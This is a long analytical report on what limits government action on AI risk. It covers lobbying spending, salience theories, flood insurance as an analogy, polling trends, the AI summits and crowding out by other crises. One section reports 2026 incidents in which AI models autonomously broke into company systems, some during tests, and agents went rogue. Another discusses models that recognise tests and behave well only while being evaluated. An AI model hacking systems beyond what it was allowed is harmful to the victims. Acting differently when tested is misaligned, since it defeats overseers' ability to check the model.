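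Companies in the United States have organised quickly to lobby on AI. Public Citizen, a consumer group, analysed federal lobbying disclosures in *Generative Influence* and counted 3,570 people who lobbied on AI in 2025. That was more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists, and 168% more than three years earlier. The count includes anyone who reported AI as an issue even once, and many of these lobbyists worked for hospitals, banks or defence firms. Public Citizen's press release, *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*, attributed only 30% of them to software and services companies.

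Lobbyists earned a record of almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reported more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36% from a year earlier. The two totals are probably based on different definitions, since Oprysko's figures imply about $39 million for early 2025, more than the $37.2 million that Bloomberg Government called a record for the end of that year.

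Lobbying figures for single companies cover everything they lobby on, including matters unrelated to AI. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any Big Tech firm, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier. POGO seems to count more spending than others do. Its percentages imply that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, while the figures from Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, add up to about $4.4 million. Issue One also found that six large technology companies paid for 324 lobbyists in that quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress.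 Separately, AI companies and investors have put over $180 million into political groups for the 2026 elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

These sums show that companies think policy is worth influencing, but they don't show which policies the companies want. POGO observes that some companies favour more oversight, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated when he told POGO that all the money is on the side of no regulation. Anthropic's lobbying in the second quarter covered AI safety standards and export controls, among other issues, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Lobbying by companies that disagree could partly cancel out.

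The timing of AI lobbying also counts against the view that companies decide the outcome regardless of public attention. Public Citizen found that the number of AI lobbyists was flat from 2020 to 2022 and then rose sharply in 2023, when ChatGPT had made AI famous. Companies seem to hire lobbyists because attention makes regulation more likely.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether companies capture regulators by flooding them with technical information that only the companies can produce. The study collected 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and extracted the sources that each comment cited. After adjusting for comment length, it found that businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research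 and law. The study found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone.

But citations don't measure influence. Tran and colleagues themselves cite earlier research in which well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had a disproportionate effect on final rules. They also cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. And a company that can get a meeting at the White House has less need to be cited.

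Rivalry between countries could block action even without any lobbying. Bengio and colleagues point out that governments increasingly see AI as economically and strategically important, and may be reluctant to accept safety measures that slow their own companies unless other countries accept comparable measures. President Trump's concern about China, for example, could stop him from slowing AI development even if he fully believed the warnings. More attention might make this worse, since evidence that AI is dangerous is often also evidence that it is powerful.

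Rivalry is hard to separate from commercial interest. On 10 December 2025, President Trump met technology executives and the lobbyist Bruce Mehlman at the White House. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) reports that they successfully pressed for strategies to secure American dominance, including more exports of AI chips. The next day, Trump signed an order meant to thwart state regulation of AI. This doesn't prove that the meeting influenced the order. Officials may sincerely think that exports will spread American technology, but selling more chips also benefits the companies that make them.

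Both this view and the attention view could explain why a government ignores AI risk during a war. A long, well-publicised debate would be a better test. If attention were the main limit, costly measures should do much better in such a debate than in quiet years. If the government still kept only the parts of a bill that companies could accept, that would support this view.

### Attention that grows by itself

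Barnett noticed in 2023 that many stories about AI catastrophe assume society will fail to see the danger coming or do little about it. He thought events had already refuted this. President Biden had issued an executive order on AI safety, Britain had held an international summit, and leading scientists had signed a statement about the risk of extinction. All of this happened while AI had done little harm and its economic effects were tiny. Barnett attributed most of this response to progress in language models and only a small part to campaigners. He expected that as AI became more capable, people would become more afraid of losing control of it and governments would regulate it more strictly.

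Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, imagined a future in which someone uses AI to make a virus that kills about 1,000 people, and the public forgets it as quickly as an oil spill. The philosopher Stefan Schubert replied that people understand oil spills and don't expect each one to be followed by something much worse. He argued that a disaster caused by a poorly understood technology that gets more powerful every year would frighten them more.

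Schubert also identifies a weakness in applying Downs's cycle to AI. People can get bored with smog because it changes little from year to year, but AI keeps changing. New models give reporters something new to write about and people new reasons to take the warnings seriously.

Barnett forecast a 60% to 90% chance that the United States would adopt AI safety regulations before 2035 with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Examples included testing a model in a simulation, questioning it after altering its internal settings, or using a second model as a lie detector. He didn't claim these methods would be foolproof.

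Barnett's forecast has about eight years left to run, but so far he has been more accurate about attention than about government. Polls show widespread worry, and Segerie's count of members of Congress who discuss loss of control has kept growing. By October 2026, members of the current Congress had introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, about half of them aimed at reducing harms, according to figures that POGO quotes. But in January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order, which Barnett had treated as one of the clearest signs that society would respond with something close to the diligence the problem deserved. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require parts of it by law.

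So attention has grown while the American government has removed some of the AI policy it had put in place. This doesn't refute Barnett, who expected regulation to grow with AI's capabilities over many years and could treat the loss of one order as a setback. But we would also expect attention to grow while safeguards stayed mostly voluntary if companies or rivalry were the obstacle.

Even a government that took AI risk seriously might miss the hardest part of the problem. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, told Barnett that he didn't expect regulators to adopt tests that would work on an AI that deliberately behaves well during testing. Barnett answered that if deception proved hard to detect, researchers would demonstrate this and regulators would adjust. As Barnett expected, there is now more evidence that models can recognise tests. Whether regulators will adjust in time depends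 on how quickly capabilities grow, and Barnett assumed the growth would be noticeable and take years.

Barnett worried mainly about bad law. In 1998 the US Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act with strong support from both parties. One provision made it illegal to get around copy protection even where the copying would have been lawful, and some critics think this discouraged research on computer security. He therefore advised people worried about AI to work on the quality of regulation and spend less effort on making sure it happens.

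If he is right, attention to AI risk should rise as AI becomes more capable and more widely used, even in years without a disaster and in countries with few campaigners. Someone who thinks attention is the main limit can accept that it will rise in the long run and still worry that it will rise too late, or that a war will displace it in the year when it matters most.

### When more attention does harm

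Leicht, in *Seductive Salience*, goes further than Barnett and argues that attention can damage AI policy. He expects AI to become a major political issue, but he doesn't expect voters to learn which of its effects are real. Once people fear losing jobs to AI, they will blame it for unemployment that has other causes. Politicians will then use AI to make the arguments they were already making. Senator Bernie Sanders can present it as another case of corporations out of control, and critics of social media companies can extend their existing complaints to it. AI policy would then depend heavily on the state of the economy and the popularity of the politicians who had taken up the issue.

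Leicht doesn't want to keep everything quiet, because some measures, such as large-scale redistribution to people who lose their jobs, can't pass without public pressure. For these, he recommends that specialists prepare good proposals early, so that politicians find them when they start looking. Perry and Uuk drew similar advice from Kingdon's policy windows.

He would keep attention away from measures that have to be precise, where a slightly wrong version could do more harm than good. These include regulation of the most advanced models and probably international treaties. Heavy-handed rules on releasing models, for instance, might lead companies to use their best systems only internally, where the public would have less influence over them. He also thinks public pressure works better for blocking policies than for designing them. Attempts in Congress to stop states from regulating AI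 failed against a coalition that ranged from artists in Nashville to people who expect AI to end the world, but the coalition's members don't agree on what they want.

His argument belongs to an older debate about publicity in American politics. In a 2021 article, Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias used the name "Secret Congress" for the many bipartisan laws that pass with little public attention. Members can trade when an issue is obscure, but when it is prominent, each party has to consider whether a deal would help the other side at the next election. The political scientist Frances Lee had already found that senators divide more sharply by party once a president takes up an issue, even one with little ideological content.

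Climate policy offers a good example. The 2009 cap-and-trade bill got enormous publicity and failed. In December 2020, Congress passed a law to cut hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners, by 85% over about 15 years. The law was part of a huge spending bill, and few voters noticed it, but major American manufacturers supported it because they had substitutes to sell. The lack of publicity may have helped, but it probably would not have been enough if those companies had opposed the law.

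Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) gives a reason to think that companies gain most from quiet politics, which is policymaking on matters the public is not following, where organised groups and experts have most influence. Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and found that managers generally got the rules they wanted. Few voters cared about takeovers, so politicians had little reason to master a technical subject and tended to defer to the managers, who knew it well. Executive pay, by contrast, made people angry, which gave politicians something to gain by defying business.

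AI safety standards look more like takeover rules than like executive pay, because they are technical and companies know far more about their models than officials do. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 AI companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks are what we would expect from quiet politics, because the companies mostly decide for themselves what to promise. Secrecy might make a compromise easier to reach, but it might also make the compromise worse.

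Leicht answers that AI differs from the fight against tobacco, in which small campaign groups faced a rich industry, because supporters of AI regulation are now well funded and have access to policymakers. He also expects companies to compromise in private because they fear what an angry public would demand later. His strategy therefore still depends on the threat of public attention. If companies thought that alarm about AI would fade in the way Downs described, they would have less reason to compromise and could just wait.

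Leicht admits he worries that his proposal is undemocratic, since it would delay the public's say on an important question. He replies that voters elect representatives to work on problems and can judge the results afterwards. He would give officials a quiet period until at least the next presidential election. This is reasonable if bad rules are easy to correct later, but less so if a catastrophe could happen first. Leicht acknowledges that people who think such a catastrophe is likely may prefer any progress they can get.

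There is little direct evidence on who is right, because AI has not yet been a top issue for most voters. If Leicht is right, AI laws passed when public attention is high are likely to be cruder and more often reversed by later governments than laws that specialists negotiate in quiet periods. If Culpepper's findings carry over to AI, laws from the quiet periods are likely to be closer to what companies wanted.

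### What would count against each view

More than one of these views can be right, because they may apply to different measures. Neglect could explain the lack of mandatory DNA screening, while companies and rivalry are more likely to prevent a long pause in AI development. For each view, the table gives one observation that would count against it as an explanation of what mainly limits action.

| What mainly limits action | What would count against it |
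|---|---|
| Scarce attention | Leaders concentrate on AI risk for several years, yet cheap and well-supported measures still don't pass. |
| Missing knowledge | Experts come to agree on a danger and a remedy, and governments still don't act. |
| Organised interests and rivalry | A government imposes a costly, binding rule against the united opposition of leading AI companies, while rival countries have no such rule. |
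| Nothing lasting, since attention will grow with AI's effects | AI becomes much more capable and widely used, but attention to its risks stays flat or falls. |
| The quality of policy, which more attention may lower | Intense public attention leads to a precise and lasting law after quiet negotiations had failed. |

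## Does alarm about AI fade after a salient event?

If scarce attention is the main limit on action, alarm about AI should fade fairly soon after the event that caused it. Barnett would expect alarm to keep growing. Floods are a useful comparison because the danger in a given place changes little from year to year, so people who become less careful a few years after a flood have not become any safer.

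### Flood insurance

Ordinary American home insurance doesn't cover flooding, so homeowners have to buy a separate policy and renew it every year. The number of these policies is therefore a fair measure of how seriously they take the risk. *Homeowners forget about past floods when assessing flood risk* (Gallagher, 2014) tracks the policies in 10,841 communities from 1990 to 2007, when the country had 643 floods serious enough for the president to declare a disaster.

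The economist Justin Gallagher compared each community's insurance with its own level in the year before a flood, adjusting for changes across its state at the time. Comparing flooded towns with dry ones would have been misleading, because a town on a river floods more often and probably buys more insurance anyway. Geography makes some towns more likely to flood, but the year in which a flood comes is close to random, so he could treat the remaining change in insurance as an effect of the flood.

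In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2013) found that the number of flood insurance policies per person rose 8% in the year of a flood and was 9% above its earlier level a year later. It then declined steadily, and after nine years he could no longer detect any effect. When another flood hit the same community, the number rose and fell in the same way.

This pattern fits better with a model in which homeowners give recent floods more weight than older ones. When Gallagher simulated homeowners who took full account of 50 years of floods, their estimates didn't move the way real purchases did. New information can't explain the pattern, because most communities already have decades of flood records and an official map of the areas at risk, so one more flood should barely change a well-informed person's estimate. Prices can't explain it either, because the federal government sets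 the premiums and doesn't raise them for a house that has flooded.

The fall in flood insurance purchases in the years after a flood looks like forgetting, but some of it may be turnover among homeowners. Gallagher had only community totals, so he couldn't tell whether an owner had let a policy lapse or had sold the house to someone who never saw the flood. Purchases fell back quickly in communities with growing populations and stayed fairly high in shrinking ones, which suggests that newcomers matter. But counties with many people moving in didn't differ clearly from the rest.

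Flood insurance take-up also rose in communities that did not flood but shared a television market with one that did. The increase was about a third as large as in the flooded communities, and it lasted six years. Local television stations ran about three times as many flood stories when there was a disaster in their area. The increase was no larger when the flooded community had a similar history of floods, which would have made its flood more informative about the other community's risk. This finding is the most relevant to AI because most people will learn of an AI incident from the news, as these homeowners learned of floods. We might therefore expect them to react less strongly and for less time than the victims, and their reaction to depend little on how much the incident reveals about the danger.

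Stated worry about AI may outlast people's willingness to pay for safety, because telling a pollster that you are worried is free, unlike buying insurance every year. If alarm about AI took nine years to fade, a legislature would have time to pass several laws.

### ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023

Attention to AI rose abruptly after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) analyses 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT that 1.6 million users posted in the two months after the release. It treats the launch as a focusing event, although Birkland used that term for sudden harms and the launch was a publicity event.

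The discussion became more critical over those two months mostly because new people joined it, rather than because anyone changed their mind. Programmers and others with technical skills tended to join early and to be positive. People whose jobs depend on writing, and who had more to fear from AI that can write, joined later and were more sceptical. Newcomers also shifted the total in Gallagher's towns. Alarm about AI could likewise seem to fade if worried people stop posting about it but stay just as worried.

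Warnings of catastrophe soon followed. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In May, the heads of several leading AI companies and hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In November the British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

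In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched leading Swedish newspapers for opinion pieces published since 2000 and found 74 that were really about AI. Three researchers judged whether each article's central argument concerned a short-term risk, a long-term or existential risk, or no risk. The number of articles rose sharply from January 2023, but most of the increase in articles about risk concerned short-term problems such as biased facial recognition. Over the whole period, 31 articles dealt with short-term risk and only 11 with long-term risk.

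Academics wrote most of those 11, a single mathematician wrote four, and politicians wrote none. Attention that depends on so few people could disappear quickly or last for years, depending on whether they stay interested. The study doesn't show which happened, because it ends on 25 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit.

Catastrophic risk was also a modest part of AI news elsewhere. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used a language model to identify the harms each article described, then sorted the resulting 47,731 harms into six categories. Broad harms to society came first, and existential risk came fifth, ahead only of environmental risk.

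*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same researchers, looks more closely at 31,252 articles from six countries. This time the classification groups economic and environmental harms together, and that combined category got the most coverage. In the United States, left-leaning outlets gave it the most attention, while right-leaning outlets wrote more about criminals and other malicious people misusing AI. The samples leave out many articles behind paywalls, and pooling almost three years of news hides any rise or fall in coverage. Still, the results suggest that a surge in news about the dangers of AI may contain little about losing control of it.

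American news coverage of AI may also be unusually cautionary. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared the lessons about AI in 12,924 English-language articles and found that those from North America tended to be more cautionary than those from China, India and the Middle East. Most of the repeated polls on AI come from the United States, so their results may not hold in countries where coverage is more positive.

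### Repeated polls since 2023

If alarm fades after an event, polls should show concern peaking and then falling. On Barnett's account, concern may drop after each event but should settle above its previous level. The polls contain examples of both patterns, and one long plateau.

In the longest series, concern about AI rose sharply in 2023 and then levelled off. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports that 37% of adults in 2021 and 38% in 2022 felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. That share jumped to 52% in 2023 and has since been 51%, 50% and, in June 2026, 52%. The share who were more excited than concerned halved over the five years, from 18% to 9%.

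If concern had faded the way flood insurance did, some of the 14-point jump should have disappeared by 2026, but none had. A flood is a single event, though, whereas people kept using ChatGPT and hearing about its successors. With these constant reminders, new worries may have replaced old ones as they faded.

Fear of extinction did fade for a while. In April 2023, shortly after the open letter, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov repeated the question later that month with nearly the same result, and also found that more people were worried about each of at least four other possible causes of extinction. On 20 November, less than three weeks after the Bletchley summit, the figure was 43%, so the summit doesn't seem to have frightened the American public.

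The figure then fell to 36% in a late-2024 survey that MarketingProfs reported. A ten-point drop in 20 months is too large to attribute to sampling error and is the clearest sign of fading concern in any of these polls. People who follow the subject had not generally lost interest, since 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were still concerned.

But the fall didn't last. YouGov found that 37% feared extinction from AI in March 2025 and 43% in June, a year before the main incidents of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% to 47%. Fear of extinction had nearly returned to its 2023 level without a new letter or summit on the scale of that year's.

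Fear of extinction plausibly depends more on the news than general unease about AI does, because people can experience AI's other effects directly, for example at work. That would explain why YouGov's figure fell and recovered while Pew's hardly moved. However, the two organisations used different questions and methods, and YouGov took few readings, at uneven intervals.

Trust in companies followed a similar course, rising slowly for two years after the first shock and then losing part of that gain. In Gallup (2026), 27% of Americans trusted businesses a lot or somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still slightly above the 2023 and 2024 levels.

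Expectations about jobs show no such dip. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reported that 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, up from 64% in 2024, and Gallup found a rise from 73% to 79% in a single year. Two readings from each pollster are too few to establish that baseline concern is rising, but the increases fit the idea that people keep worrying about harms they can see around them without a dramatic event to remind them.

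### The government summits

The international AI summits are a record of governments' attention. The first, at Bletchley, was called the AI Safety Summit, and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognising the potential for catastrophic harm from the most advanced models. At Seoul in May 2024, the hosts added innovation and inclusion to the agenda alongside safety, though 16 companies also promised to publish plans for managing severe risks.

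The French government called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and focused much more on investment, jobs and the public benefits of AI. US Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that nobody would win the future of AI by hand-wringing about safety. India held the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, with development and wider access to AI among its main themes.

Official attention to AI as a whole didn't fade over these 27 months. The meetings got bigger, and heads of government kept coming. But the share of that attention devoted to catastrophe shrank. Safety had lost its central place within 15 months of Bletchley, a quick decline compared with the one in flood insurance.

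Public opinion explains little of the summits' shift away from safety. The Paris summit did fall between two of YouGov's lowest readings of fear that AI will cause human extinction, but that fear had recovered by the Delhi summit, and the theme had not moved back towards safety.

The choice of host may explain more of the change in themes. Britain's prime minister in 2023, Rishi Sunak, took a personal interest in catastrophic risk, while France wanted investment in its AI companies and India wanted AI to serve poorer countries. The American government also changed hands three weeks before the Paris summit. Four summits, each with a different lead host, are too few to distinguish a general loss of interest from these particular causes, and all of them took place before the disclosures of summer 2026.

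### The disclosures of 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed that an AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure and carried out the whole attack autonomously. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible. Doglu (2026) argues in *AI Reputation in Media* that the incident turned the loss of human control from a hypothetical risk into a reported event.

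Similar incidents at other companies soon became public. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). CNN reported a case at Meta in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). In September, The Indian Express reported Google's first known case in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

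These disclosures only partly fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because OpenAI could usually prepare its account before anyone else described what had happened. Most of its 19 cases dated from May or June, which gave the company weeks or months to decide how to present them. The Hugging Face case is an exception, since the victim went public before OpenAI did.

News coverage expressed more worry about AI. Doglu summarises an analysis by CARMA, a media-measurement firm, of 3,481 articles published between July and September by 500 major outlets in 44 markets. In that period, 41% of the coverage presented AI as a risk or a harm, compared with 28% in 2025. In September, fear and concern made up 38% of the emotional signals that CARMA recorded and excitement made up 32%, the first time that fear and concern had exceeded excitement.

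Coverage mostly became more balanced rather than more hostile. Positive articles fell from 47% in the first half of the year to 32%, while balanced ones rose from 12% to 32% and all others fell from 41% to 36%. Reporters seem mainly to have added warnings to stories that would otherwise have been favourable. The figures also don't show how much of the news as a whole was about AI risk. CARMA's *How media narratives and public opinion are reshaping AI's future*, the previous edition, covered 6,006 articles from 45 markets, but the size of a sample doesn't measure the volume of coverage.

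On at least one evening, AI risk topped the media agenda. *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* (Bonilla, 2026), a post on the conservative site NewsBusters, called it the "consensus top story" on the main American newscasts of 14 September. Bonilla thought the coverage hysterical, but viewers could easily check his claim about what the programmes had led with.

Pollsters found more concern in the same weeks. In a YouGov survey of 18 to 21 September, published under a headline that described concerns as "rising quickly", 45% of independents called the risks of AI very serious. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* described a similar trend in Britain after a week of warnings. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI's development, not stop it.

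Since 2023, concern about AI ending humanity has risen among liberals but not among conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals were concerned in 2023 and 61% in September 2026, while the figure for conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If the disclosures had frightened everyone who heard about them, both groups should have become more worried. Perhaps conservatives heard less about them, or trusted the reports less. Liberals may also have come to associate AI with President Trump and the technology executives around him. If so, their concern could last as long as that association does, whatever happens in the news.

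It is too early to know whether this alarm will fade. Less than five months have passed since the Hugging Face breach, and new disclosures continued for at least the first three months. Despite high concern, AI was not among the leading issues that Saad found before the midterm elections. The Quinnipiac University Poll measured concern about human survival on 30 September, near the height of the coverage, and worded its question differently from YouGov, so its figure can't extend YouGov's series.

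Pew's survey may provide a better test, because its last round ended on 28 June, less than three weeks before the first disclosure. If Pew asks the same question in the summer of 2027, a figure well above 52% would suggest that the floor had risen again. A figure close to 52% would suggest that September's alarm had passed or had never reached people who weren't already concerned.

### How often events happen

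The disclosures of 2026 differed from the warnings of 2023 in how quickly they followed one another. An invented example shows why this could matter. Suppose that AI risk normally takes up 2% of the news, that an incident adds 10 percentage points, and that the extra coverage halves every two months. After *t* months, the percentage of news about AI risk is:

2 + 10 × 2^(−*t*/2)

Coverage starts at 12%, falls to 7% after two months, and drops below 4% after about 4.6 months. A legislature that needed a year to pass a law would lose most of the attention within the first six months. A bigger incident that added 20 points would keep coverage above 4% for only two months longer, because the extra coverage would halve to 10 points in the first two months.

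Now suppose that an incident of the original size happens every three months. Each one arrives before the coverage of the last has died away, so the remainders add up. In three months, extra coverage shrinks to about 35% of what it was. Once the pattern has settled, which takes about a year, the extra coverage just after each incident (*P*) has to equal the new 10 points plus 35% of the previous peak:

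*P* = 10 + 0.35*P*

This gives about 15.5 points. Coverage therefore falls from about 17.5% after each incident to about 7.5% just before the next. The table compares this with less frequent incidents, using the same invented numbers.

| Size and frequency of incidents | Lowest coverage | Highest coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points, every six months | 3.4% | 13.4% |
| 20 points, every six months | 4.9% | 24.9% |
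| 10 points, every three months | 7.5% | 17.5% |

Starting from the first row, making incidents twice as frequent raises the lowest level of coverage much more than making them twice as big. Both changes add the same total coverage over a year, but frequent incidents spread it more evenly. That should help with work that needs steady attention, such as negotiating a long bill. A rare and very large incident would do more for a proposal that needs one moment of overwhelming pressure to get past its opponents. Jones and Baumgartner's account of policy, in which pressure builds until a blockage gives way, suggests that some proposals need such a moment.

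The example also assumes that the tenth incident gets as much coverage as the first. Hilgartner and Bosk would doubt this, since they thought audiences tire of repetition. If each incident added only half as much as the one before, coverage would peak below 4% at the fifth incident, a year after the first. Schubert would answer that AI keeps changing, so a new incident can show people something they haven't seen before.

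Gallagher's results somewhat support the more durable version, because later floods produced much the same response as earlier ones. But the median county in his study had three major floods in 18 years, far enough apart for a flood to become news again. The AI disclosures of 2026 were only weeks apart, so readers may get used to them much sooner.

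## Do other crises push AI risk aside?

Events unrelated to AI could also make alarm about it fade. The United States and Israel began military strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, and in October the war was still among voters' main issues, though behind the cost of living. Either issue could have taken attention away from AI, an effect called crowding out.

The claim that a war pushes AI risk aside may mean that people can only worry so much, that the news has only so much space, or that officials have only so much time. Evidence for one of these limits isn't evidence for the others, since voters could stay just as worried about AI while newspapers stopped writing about it. If worry is limited, campaigners lose public support in every crisis and have to win it back. If only news space or officials' time is limited, the support will still be there when the crisis ends.

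### Limits on worry

In 1991 the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer found that people tended to prefer serious losses to be spread out over time. They suggested that we have limited emotional resources for coping with bad events, and that these resources take time to recover. The psychologist Elke Weber later applied the idea to risk. Her hypothesis, the finite pool of worry, is that worry about one threat lowers worry about others.

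Evidence from the 2008 recession seemed to support her. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) cites two earlier studies in which the recession displaced concern about climate change, and people expressed this loss of concern as doubt that the problem was real or severe. Americans' worry about global warming also fell in those years, but Republicans and Democrats were moving apart on climate at the same time, so the recession may explain only part of the fall.

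*Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* contrasts the finite pool of worry with affect generalization, in which worry about one threat spreads to others. Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky found evidence of this in 1983, when people who read about one kind of death raised their estimates of how often other things kill. People may also deliberately give a chronic problem lower priority during an emergency, which would reduce its salience even if they were as worried about it as before.

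COVID-19 gave researchers a better test than the recession because it arrived suddenly and didn't make climate change any less dangerous. Evensen and colleagues surveyed 2,777 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and contacted them again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown, when 1,858 answered. Because the same people were being compared, any change in the results had to come from people changing their answers.

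The answers hardly changed. Answers to three of the four questions about how serious climate change was did not differ significantly. On the fourth, about the danger to "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Respondents were also slightly more likely than before to accept that climate change was real and that humans were causing it. During a lockdown, 55% called climate change a bigger threat to the world's future than COVID-19, and 33% said the reverse.

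Attention to climate change did fall. Evensen and colleagues also examined almost 124 million tweets from the United Kingdom and found that the share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic took hold to 0.064% from March to August 2020.

The survey asked people what they believed about climate change, which may differ from how worried they felt. The 14 months between the two rounds also included school strikes, the Extinction Rebellion protests and the Australian wildfires, which could have offset any drop in concern from the pandemic. Evensen and colleagues doubted this, because hearing about these events did not correlate significantly with changes in people's answers.

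Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, tested worry and attention separately in the United States, Italy and China. Weber was one of the researchers, so this was partly a test of her own hypothesis. As people became more worried about COVID-19 and paid more attention to it, they paid less attention to climate change but didn't worry less about it. The researchers concluded that attention may be finite, but found limited evidence that worry is.

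*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), an early poster on the project, drew on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. Attention to terrorism also fell, while worry about it rose. But attention to the economy and unemployment increased along with attention to COVID-19, presumably because the pandemic was putting people out of work. A crisis can therefore increase attention to an issue that people connect with it. In a recession, the public might pay more attention to jobs lost to AI, but would probably pay less to the chance of an AI catastrophe, as it did to terrorism in 2020.

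Some evidence supports the original hypothesis. *The finite pool of worry* (2022), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, quotes research that found less fear and anger in climate tweets from 2019 to 2021 when COVID-19 cases and deaths rose. People may have worried less about climate change, or the most worried people may have switched to tweeting about the pandemic. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, calls the evidence mixed and cites work in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts. That finding may be more relevant to a country at war than the pandemic studies are.

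Worry about AI could also fall later if people stop paying attention to it. CU Boulder (2020) describes experiments in which people found an environmental risk more frightening after researchers drew their attention to it, even momentarily. If the reverse also holds over longer periods, a war that kept AI out of the news for several years might eventually make people less worried about it. The pandemic studies covered too short a time to rule this out.

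Evensen and colleagues suggested that climate change had become a "permanent member" of people's pool of worry as they grew familiar with it. AI has had much less time to become one, but the Iran war doesn't seem to have reduced concern about it. Pew found about as much concern in June 2026, roughly four months into the war, as in 2025, though concern might have risen without the war.

### Limits on news space

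The best evidence that one news story can crowd out another, and thereby change what a government does, comes from American aid after natural disasters abroad. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, begin with two storms in India. The first killed 250 people when there was little other breaking news. American television covered it, and two days later the US ambassador declared a disaster, which released aid. About a year later, a similar storm killed 278 people on the day that a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. The networks covered the shooting and ignored the storm, and the storm's victims got no American relief.

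Two storms are weak evidence, and comparing disasters with and without coverage would be misleading, because the worst disasters tend to get both coverage and aid. Eisensee and Strömberg needed something that affected coverage but was unrelated to how badly victims needed help. They used the Olympic Games, which take up airtime but don't make a flood in Bangladesh any more or less deadly. They also measured how crowded the news was by the number of minutes evening broadcasts gave to their top three segments. On the day of the O.J. Simpson verdict in 1995, those segments together averaged 16 and a half minutes of a half-hour programme.

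The study covered 5,212 disasters between 1968 and 2002, about one in five of which received relief. During the Olympics, a disaster's chances of being in the news and of receiving relief were each about 5 percentage points lower, which made relief roughly a quarter less common.

Eisensee and Strömberg also expressed the effect in deaths. Ten times as many deaths raised the chance of relief by about 10.2 percentage points, while going from the quietest news period to the busiest lowered it by about 7.6. To make up for the busy news, the number of deaths would have to be higher by a factor of:

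10^(7.6/10.2) ≈ 5.6

By a similar calculation, a disaster during the Olympics had to cause three times as many casualties as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief.

News coverage affected relief for some disasters more than others. An enormous earthquake would get aid anyway, and many small floods would get none even if televised. Across all disasters, coverage probably raised the chance of relief by no more than 16 percentage points. But for borderline disasters, which reached the news only when little else was happening, the estimated increase was around 70 percentage points, with a wide margin of error.

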